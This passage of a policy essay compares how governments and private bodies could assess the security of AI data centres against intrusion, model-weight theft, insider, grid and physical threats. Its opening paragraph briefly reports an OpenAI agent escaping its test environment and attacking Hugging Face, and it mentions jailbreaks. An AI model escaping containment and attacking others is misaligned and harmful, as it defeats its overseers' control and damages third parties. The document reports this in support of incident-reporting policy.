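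The White House task force is working on a separate system for AI developers. Michael is to build it, and Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The need became obvious in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. AI companies then disclosed similar cases, often weeks or months after they happened. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), the members met on 12 November and discussed national reporting standards for developers and ways for infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

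Such fear is understandable because the existing legal protection keeps expiring. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they monitor their own networks for attacks and share what they find with one another or the government. The Congressional Research Service said the Act would expire on 30 January 2026. Congress later extended it to 30 September, and Constantin reported in November that it would expire in December. The December date is probably due to Congress attaching the Act to the temporary law that funds the government, which runs out on 11 December.

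A short lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but a company's lawyers then have to consider each case, which could cause a serious delay on a campus with three companies. If the cloud operator finds malicious firmware on its management controllers, the AI developer needs to know within hours, because the developer's weights may be on the same servers. The companies could write a duty to give this warning into their contracts, which wouldn't expire every few months.

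### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Designation gave the industry a dedicated team of officials and better access to the security agencies, but created no legal duties. The duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. The bill as introduced makes the communications regulator, Ofcom, and the science and technology department joint regulators of data centres, with Ofcom doing the day-to-day work.

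The European Union relies mainly on NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that each member country must turn into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 countries for being late. Australia regulates some data centres under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which it extended to data storage and processing in 2021.

| | United Kingdom (bill as introduced) | European Union (NIS2) | Australia |
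|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Data centres of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner | Medium and large providers of data centre services | Providers whose sites mainly serve governments or critical infrastructure companies |
| First report | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 |
| Who receives it | The regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | The national authority or incident response team | The Australian Signals Directorate |
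| Who may inspect | The regulator, or an inspector it appoints | The national authority, including by random checks at large providers | The Department of Home Affairs, with consent or a warrant |
| Maximum fine | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | For large providers, at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Under A$100,000 for a company that fails to report |

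Fines under NIS2 can be far larger than Australia's. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €200 million under NIS2, while the Australian penalty for failing to report is less than the cost of 20 minutes of the 100,000-accelerator run in the earlier example. Australia relies more on direct intervention. In a serious cyber incident, its government can order a company to act and, as a last resort, send in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA. For the systems it considers most important, the government can also require a vulnerability assessment or have its own officers carry one out.

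The three regimes also differ in which AI data centres they cover, as the two hypothetical sites from the discussion of critical infrastructure show. The service site, which runs models for hospitals and the armed forces, would probably fall under all three. The training site, which serves only its developer, would be covered in Britain because it is far larger than 10 MW. Australia's law probably wouldn't cover it, since it has no government or critical infrastructure customers. NIS2 might not cover it either if the developer owned and ran it, because NIS2 doesn't count a company's own in-house data centre as a data centre service. If the developer rented it from a landlord, as at Abilene, NIS2 would cover the landlord.

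When a developer rents a data centre, NIS2 places the duty to report on the company that provides it, but an intruder who steals weights with a developer's password may leave no trace in that company's systems. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring developers that offer the most capable models in the EU to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties apply even if the servers are in Texas, although the Commission can't send inspectors there.

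The EU pays less attention to physical attacks than the title of its other directive, on the resilience of critical entities, might suggest. Member countries had until July 2026 to identify their critical entities, which can include data centre providers. But the directive exempts digital infrastructure from its rules on resilience plans, background checks and incident reports, on the grounds that NIS2 already covers all hazards. NIS2 does require companies to protect the physical environment of their systems, but its inspectors will mostly be cybersecurity specialists, who may have less experience assessing physical defences such as blast walls. Australia's law is more explicit, requiring operators to have a written risk management programme that covers physical hazards, staff and suppliers as well as cyberattacks.

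### Coverage of each vulnerability class in the United States

In the United States, more bodies share responsibility for remote intrusions than for any other threat to data centres. A cloud operator that discovers a compromised server could reasonably call CISA, the NSA, the FBI or the Treasury's clearinghouse, and may soon be able to use the task force's reporting system as well. The operator of a cooling plant has fewer options. If an intruder used a supplier's stolen login to shut down the pumps, CISA could offer advice and the grid operator would want to know why demand had dropped, but neither would have had a duty to check the plant beforehand. Local building and fire inspectors probably have the clearest right to enter, but they look for fire hazards and unsafe wiring.

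The table covers a private site in the United States. Contracts include those with the Pentagon and those under FedRAMP, which covers cloud services that other agencies use.

| Vulnerability class | Who advises or collects information | Who can impose requirements | Gap or overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into computing systems | NSA, CISA, NIST, FBI, the Treasury's clearinghouse | Government customers, through contracts | Much overlapping advice, no inspection of sites without government work |
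| Theft of or tampering with models | NSA, CAISI, FBI, the White House task force | Government customers, through contracts | Agencies test what models can do, but not how well developers guard them |
| Compromised equipment | NSA, CISA, Commerce Department | FCC for new products, Commerce for transactions | Two agencies overlap on imports, but neither routinely checks what a site has installed |
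| Insiders | FBI, NSA | Pentagon, for staff on classified work | No general federal vetting rule for other staff |
| Power and cooling controls on the site | CISA, Energy Department | No federal body, for security | No one has a duty to test them against an intruder |
| Disturbance of the grid | NERC, regional grid operators | FERC and NERC once the standards take effect, and the Texas regulator | Rules address accidents more than deliberate interference |
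| Physical attack | CISA, FBI, local police | Local building and fire inspectors, for safety | No one has a duty to assess resistance to bombs, gunfire or drones |

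## Who should assess them

An assessor of AI data centres has to know how the most capable attackers work, and much of that knowledge is secret. The assessor also needs engineers who understand accelerators, management controllers and chillers, and permission to test this equipment on site. The company under assessment should not be able to influence the result, but someone must be able to make the company fix the problems the assessor finds. Its staff have to trust the assessor enough to admit weaknesses that an inspection would miss.

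Meeting one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. An engineer who tells an inspector about a badly configured firewall may be supplying evidence for a fine. US aviation handles this by having one agency collect reports and another impose fines. Since 1976 pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. It still inspects airlines and fines them on other evidence.

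An assessor's expertise can conflict with its independence. Most US experts in AI security work outside government, many of them at the AI developers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). An assessor who hires from the developers gets people who know the systems but may own shares in their old employer or hope to work there again. Secrecy can also keep flaws from being fixed, because a landlord's maintenance engineer who has no security clearance can't be told about a classified flaw.

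Access is also a risk, because an attacker could use a good assessment to decide where to start. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments for chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied any of the data.

### Do companies spend too little on security?

Companies already have reasons to protect their sites, so the case for outside assessment depends partly on whether those reasons are strong enough. IAPS argues that they are not, because companies would suffer only part of the harm from a breach and are therefore likely to spend too little on preventing one. Some steps in this argument are better supported than others.

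The first premise is that a breach harms people outside the company. This is clear for outages. In October 2025, a configuration error in one Amazon region disrupted banks, airlines and payment apps, and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), which contains Montgomery's testimony to Congress. The harm from a stolen model is harder to measure, but according to IAPS it includes damage to national security and to competitors.

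The second premise is that the company doesn't pay for this harm. Under its standard terms, Amazon credits customers of its main computing service 30 per cent of their monthly bill if availability is below 99 per cent but at least 95. A 15-hour outage in a 30-day month reduces availability to 97.9 per cent, so a customer who pays $10,000 a month and loses $1 million in sales would get a $3,000 credit. People harmed by a stolen model usually have no contract with the developer.

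The third premise is that companies buy security only when it saves them money. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $500 million and everyone else $2 billion, and a measure costing $20 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 5 to 3 per cent. The developer would reject the measure because it would reduce its own expected losses by only $10 million a year, even though it would reduce those of society as a whole by $50 million. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly broad assumptions, a company should spend at most about 37 per cent of its expected loss on preventing a breach. That limit is about $9 million a year if the developer counts only its own losses, and $46 million if it counts everyone's.

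The result depends heavily on how much the developer expects to lose. If it put its own loss at $1.5 billion, it would save $30 million a year and buy the measure without any pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that developers have commercial reasons to defend their models against competitors, criminals, insiders and industrial spies, but argues that this protection stops at the company's perimeter. In CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*, Grant Geyer of the security company Claroty goes further and argues that companies that invest early in resilience will gain a competitive advantage. Claroty sells such protection, but his argument is reasonable for uptime, since a spare transformer, for example, can easily pay for itself.

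The argument is therefore weak for outages at a training site, where the developer bears most of the loss. It is stronger for outages at a site that hospitals depend on, and probably strongest for theft by a foreign state, because the developer keeps its copy of the model while others bear much of the harm.

Customers can't easily tell which companies have invested enough in security. IAPS expects a security standard to let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. That is a good reason for independent inspection even if companies already invest enough.

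Underinvestment is a weaker reason for outside assessment than it seems. Even if an assessor told the developer about the weakness in the example, fixing it would still leave the developer $10 million a year worse off. The argument therefore supports compulsory repairs or public subsidies more than it supports advice. It also assumes that governments would do better, though IAPS itself notes that foreign hackers frequently breach high-security government systems.

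### An intelligence agency

The NSA knows how foreign intelligence agencies break into networks because it watches them do it and carries out similar operations itself. It can therefore know about unpublished attack methods that a private auditor couldn't learn about from the news. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly chose the NSA to write the AI security playbook because of this knowledge. Kelly said their bill would help the agency "spot attacks early", according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*.

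Companies have found this kind of help useful. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, who testified alongside Visner in April, praised the Enduring Security Framework, a partnership between industry and government agencies including the NSA. He said it gave telecommunications companies intelligence they would not otherwise have had and led to better protection for 5G networks and supply chains.

The main objection is that the NSA also benefits from weaknesses. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company. In 2017 unknown hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals. An operator that lets the agency inspect its network has to trust the agency to report every flaw it finds. Foreign customers may doubt that it will, especially after the Snowden leaks.

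Britain's scrutiny of Huawei shows that an intelligence agency can supervise technical assessments and publish unwelcome findings. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in England where vetted engineers examined its equipment. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, later chaired a board that oversaw the work and published annual reports. In 2019 the board sharply criticised the quality of Huawei's engineering. However, Huawei had little choice about cooperating if it wanted to sell to British networks.

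The NSA's conduct is harder for outsiders to check. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in 2024 for records of how it uses AI. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the agency escaped steep budget cuts but went through a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025. NSA staff also have no special expertise in fire suppression or electrical transformers. The agency seems better suited to telling other assessors what to test and testing a few of the most sensitive sites itself than to carrying out routine inspections.

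### A civilian infrastructure agency

Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, told CyberScoop that CISA is the best choice to lead on AI security because of its legal mission, its experience with eight other sectors and its familiarity with problems that cross industries. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that Jen Easterly, a former head of the agency, wants it to work with AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix the most serious flaws.

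CISA has also done similar work. From 2007 until the law lapsed in July 2023, the Department of Homeland Security inspected chemical plants that terrorists might target. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, took over the programme. Inspectors examined physical security, computer systems and staff vetting at about 3,200 sites. The government could fine a company or order a site to close. CISA said that more than a third of inspections found at least one security gap. A programme for large AI data centres would cover far fewer sites, though each would be more complicated.

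The chemical programme started badly, and in 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review the security plans awaiting approval. CISA's present condition gives little reason to expect a new programme to start faster. Montgomery cited the agency's own estimate that 40 per cent of posts in key areas were vacant, and Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told Axios that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to take part in planning for AI. Montgomery added that CISA had never carried out a 2021 GAO recommendation to assess how effective its support for the communications industry was.

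Congress could reverse CISA's staff cuts, so they are a reason to fund the agency before giving it new duties. In ClearanceJobs' *Congress questions whether AI data centers should be declared critical infrastructure* (2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly warns that a new designation would be ceremonial if CISA were losing capacity at the same time.

Trust may take longer to rebuild than staffing. After the Trump administration suspended the old framework for confidential meetings with industry, company leaders cancelled meetings and refused to share a working group's findings, according to Montgomery. Experts and industry officials told Cybersecurity Dive that government and infrastructure companies now trust and understand each other less. A 2002 law keeps information that companies voluntarily give CISA from the public and largely bars regulators from using it.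 The law doesn't cover information that CISA would obtain through compulsory inspections, so Congress would need to write separate rules for that.

### A technical body

Leading developers already let CAISI test their models voluntarily. CAISI can't fine them, so they have less to fear from being open. Its staff also understand the systems that attackers increasingly use. CAISI could, for example, test whether a new model can break into a replica of a data centre's management network. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISI and CISA to jointly publish minimum security requirements for AI data centres.

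NIST, which houses CAISI, also has expertise in buildings. In 2002 Congress gave it the power to investigate building failures, and it investigated the collapse of the World Trade Center. The law bars anyone from using reports from these investigations in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it safer for owners and engineers to cooperate.

The Institute for Law & AI describes government AI teams, including CAISI's, as small, overextended and lacking breadth. Inspecting data centres would leave these teams less time to test models, and demand for model testing is growing. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the administration urging it to make federal standards and independent testing compulsory for AI models, but their letter did not cover data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

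CAISI also depends on other agencies for classified intelligence and can't order repairs. These would be serious weaknesses if it inspected sites, but not if it wrote the standard for inspections. Other assessors can't work consistently until someone defines the tests a site has to pass, and the engineers who write those tests don't need to visit every site.

### An industry body with binding standards

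Power companies founded NERC as a voluntary organisation in 1968, after a blackout in the north-eastern United States. In 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people, and two years later Congress made reliability standards compulsory. Industry engineers now draft and vote on the standards, and FERC decides whether to approve them. For data centres, this model would combine the operators' knowledge with the government's power to punish, and the industry would fund it. Mayer proposed a coordinating council of data centre companies that resembles NERC in its voluntary years, and asked for cooperation rather than fines.

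Drafting standards by committee can be slow, but it can be quick when the regulator sets a deadline. FERC ordered a standard on supply chain security in July 2016, and it took effect in October 2020, by which time a data centre might have replaced its accelerators. NERC's standards for large computing sites passed their final ballot about three months after FERC's order of July 2026.

A harder problem is that the companies that vote on the rules also have to obey them. Three companies hold 63 per cent of the data centre market, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. They could favour weak rules, or rules too expensive for smaller rivals. FERC limits this danger in the power industry because it can reject a standard or order a new one. Data centre security has no equivalent regulator, so Congress would have to create one or give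 the job to an existing agency.

NERC's secrecy also limits what outsiders learn. In 2019 it imposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards without naming the company. Publishing the name could have helped an attacker, but if data centres were assessed the same way, a hospital choosing between them would want to know which operators had been penalised.

### Auditors and insurers

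Private auditors can work in many countries, hire specialists at market salaries and expand as the industry grows. Matt Wyckhouse, who runs the security company Finite State, which sells tools for checking software supply chains, told ClearanceJobs that data centres should move from voluntary checklists to continuous assurance based on evidence about every component. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has set up an institute to promote outside audits of safety and security at leading AI companies.

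The usual objection to having clients pay their auditors is that the auditors are reluctant to upset them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent actually did. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

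A fund for data centre audits could work the same way, with every large site paying a fee. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two competent, honest red teams can reach different results. Honest auditors can also miss things. Target passed an audit of its payment card security in September 2013, shortly before thieves used a refrigeration contractor's credentials to get into its network.

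Auditors are also limited by what they may examine and what their standards cover. IAPS is concerned about attackers who measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to infer secret information, and notes that independent researchers have difficulty studying such attacks because chip designs are proprietary. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing data centre standards rarely require controls on emissions outside classified sites. A site could therefore pass its audit without being checked for this weakness.

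Insurers lose money when they overlook a weakness, so they have a better reason than auditors to be strict. The two can also work together, as they do in the US nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants. The industry's mutual insurer considers these ratings when it sets premiums, so a poorly rated plant pays more for insurance even though the ratings are confidential.

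Assessment by insurers would work well for fires, leaks and ordinary crime, but much less well for attacks by states. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude war and the most damaging state-backed attacks. Insurers also normally cover losses to the policyholder and perhaps its customers, not the harm to a country whose rival obtains a stolen model. An insurer would encourage an operator to buy a spare transformer, but would have little reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence agency.

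### The operators themselves

Operators can test their systems every day and repair faults without waiting for a report. They also know which equipment is fragile, while an outside team could stop a training run by accident. Operators already do most of the assessing. Owners have largely set the security requirements for data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*.

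Doc McConnell, head of policy at Finite State, thinks the real value comes from companies and government identifying risks together and pooling resources. Some of this already happens through the IT industry's information-sharing centre. The federal government also plans an information-sharing centre for AI, which would be the first to focus on a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

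An operator that assesses itself can choose not to look for or disclose problems that would be expensive to fix. Its security team may report to a manager who has promised a new model by a certain date. OpenAI's decision not to notify the authorities of its 2023 breach may have been reasonable given what it knew, but nobody outside the company could check its judgement that the attacker had acted alone. Operators' own tests are essential, but customers and governments need someone else to check a sample of them.

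### Two proposals for dividing the work

IAPS would divide the work among existing US agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation would give CISA a larger role.

| Task | IAPS | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | NIST's computer security division, with CAISI, the NSA, the defence and homeland security departments, and industry | CISA and CAISI publish the first requirements |
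| Inspect sites | No inspector in its list of recommendations | A CISA task force |
| Collect incident reports | Homeland Security, by law or through a voluntary scheme | Homeland Security, by law |
| Reduce dependence on risky suppliers | Commerce Department, with Defense and Homeland Security | A lead agency for the new AI sector |
| Pay for research | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | DARPA |
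| Make companies comply | Conditions in government purchases and export licences | Enforceable standards, with new powers from Congress |

IAPS wants NIST to begin with current best practice and add protection against attacks by states in later phases. This is practical because an early version could help ordinary sites within a year or two, while engineers worked on the harder problems. But unless someone inspects the sites, the standard depends on companies describing their own security accurately. Conditions on government purchases and exports also don't cover a site in the United States that does no government work.

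Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress order the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a task force on AI data centres. The task force would look for weaknesses in the centres' buildings, computer systems and staffing, and would work with the companies on standards that the government could enforce. The proposal doesn't specify how often inspectors would visit, whether a company could refuse them or who could read their reports.

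The task force could cost about $22.5 million a year, or roughly 1 per cent of CISA's proposed 2027 budget. This assumes 100 important sites, with ten people spending three weeks a year on each. That is 3,000 weeks of work, or 75 full-time inspectors if each works 40 weeks a year, at $300,000 a person including overheads. Recruiting 75 people with the right skills would be harder than funding them.

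CISA could start with fewer people if private auditors did the routine inspections. NIST would write the tests, and the NSA would tell NIST and the auditors which attacks to plan for. A central fund would pay the auditors and assign them at random, as in Gujarat. CISA would repeat a tenth of the inspections, which would take seven or eight people on the same assumptions. It would also need legal power to order repairs. Dividing the work this way seems more achievable than giving any one body the whole job, but it would require a new law, and agencies would probably still argue over who was in charge.

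### A campus with three companies

On a campus like Abilene, a landlord might own the cooling plant, while a cloud operator runs the servers and an AI developer owns the model. If the chiller manufacturer has a permanent remote connection to the landlord's controls, and a forgotten cable links those controls to the operator's management network, an intruder could stop the cooling or try to reach the model's weights.

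An auditor working for only one of the companies might not find the whole route. Equinix's *Securing Critical Infrastructure for the Public Sector* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the landlord handles physical and environmental security while customers have their own responsibilities. The forgotten cable lies where two companies' responsibilities meet, so the leases should let a single auditor examine all three companies.

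The landlord would have to make the repair, but the developer would gain most from it. If the repair costs $2 million and prevents a 1 per cent annual chance of a ten-day outage, it saves the training run in the earlier example an expected $720,000 a year, or $10.8 million over a 15-year lease. The developer should therefore be willing to pay for it if the landlord won't. They can agree on this without a regulator once someone has told them about the cable.

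All three companies should learn that the route exists. But the landlord doesn't need to know how the developer stores its weights, and another tenant on the same campus may be the developer's competitor. The auditor could give each company the findings it has to act on and send the full report to CISA, whose inspectors could check that the repair closed the whole route.

### An American-owned site abroad

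OpenAI's Stargate programme has active or planned sites in countries including Norway and Japan, according to the American Security Project. An assessor might find that such a site keeps its only backup transformer beside the main one, so a single drone could destroy both, and that local contractors can enter the room where the model weights are stored.

CISA has no right to inspect a data centre in another country. The NSA may know more than anyone about the threat, but the host government could reasonably object to a foreign intelligence agency inspecting its infrastructure. The developer could also reasonably object to an inspection by the host's intelligence service, which might want the model weights. An independent auditor whom both governments accept is the most promising candidate, and could ask both for intelligence about likely attackers.

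The United States has some leverage because it controls exports of accelerators. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a special authorisation for foreign data centres, under which US officials could review sites in person. IAPS wants the government to use export permissions to discourage the use of Chinese components. The government could also require an approved audit before it allows accelerators to be exported.

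The owner can pay to move the transformer and restrict the contractors' access, but it can't supply air defence. The American Security Project says that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to American-linked sites abroad, or who is liable if an attack shuts one down. The US government, the host government and the owner would have to agree on both points before construction. The host has a reason to contribute because it wants the computing. The United States has one because, as the American Security Project warns, countries may turn to Chinese suppliers if American sites become targets.

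The auditor would probably have to write two reports, because the host's regulator and emergency services need to know about power, fire and building access, while the US government needs to know how well the site protects its weights and accelerators. Neither audience needs the other's full report, but the owner should have both.

### A substation outside the fence

A power company owns a substation that supplies one large campus. The transformers are visible from a public road, and a spare would take months to arrive. The campus's auditor can see that the transformers are exposed but has no right to enter the substation.

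Power companies already have to assess some substations under a physical security standard that FERC ordered after the 2013 Metcalf shooting. Owners of large transmission substations must identify those whose loss could destabilise the grid, and an independent reviewer checks the result. A substation that mainly serves one campus may not qualify, because losing it would black out the campus but not the region. The American Security Project argues more broadly that data centre inspections concentrate on the site while other regulators oversee the systems that supply it. NERC is best placed to assess such substations because it already audits their owners, but it would need a standard that counts harm to an important customer as well as harm to the grid.

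Suppose a wall and a spare transformer cost $10 million. If the power company spreads the cost evenly over a million customers, each pays $10 to protect a private data centre. If the campus pays, the cost equals about 33 hours of lost computing in the earlier example. The campus should therefore pay for most of it, unless the substation also serves a hospital or a town. State utility regulators usually decide how power companies recover such costs, so the data centre's own regulator could not decide alone who pays.

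The power company has good reason to keep the assessment confidential, and the existing standard requires it to protect such information. The campus operator may therefore have no right to read a report about equipment it depends on. The power company could instead tell the operator how long repairs would take and whether a spare is available, without revealing where the substation is weakest. The operator needs those facts to decide how much generator fuel to store and whether to rent capacity elsewhere.
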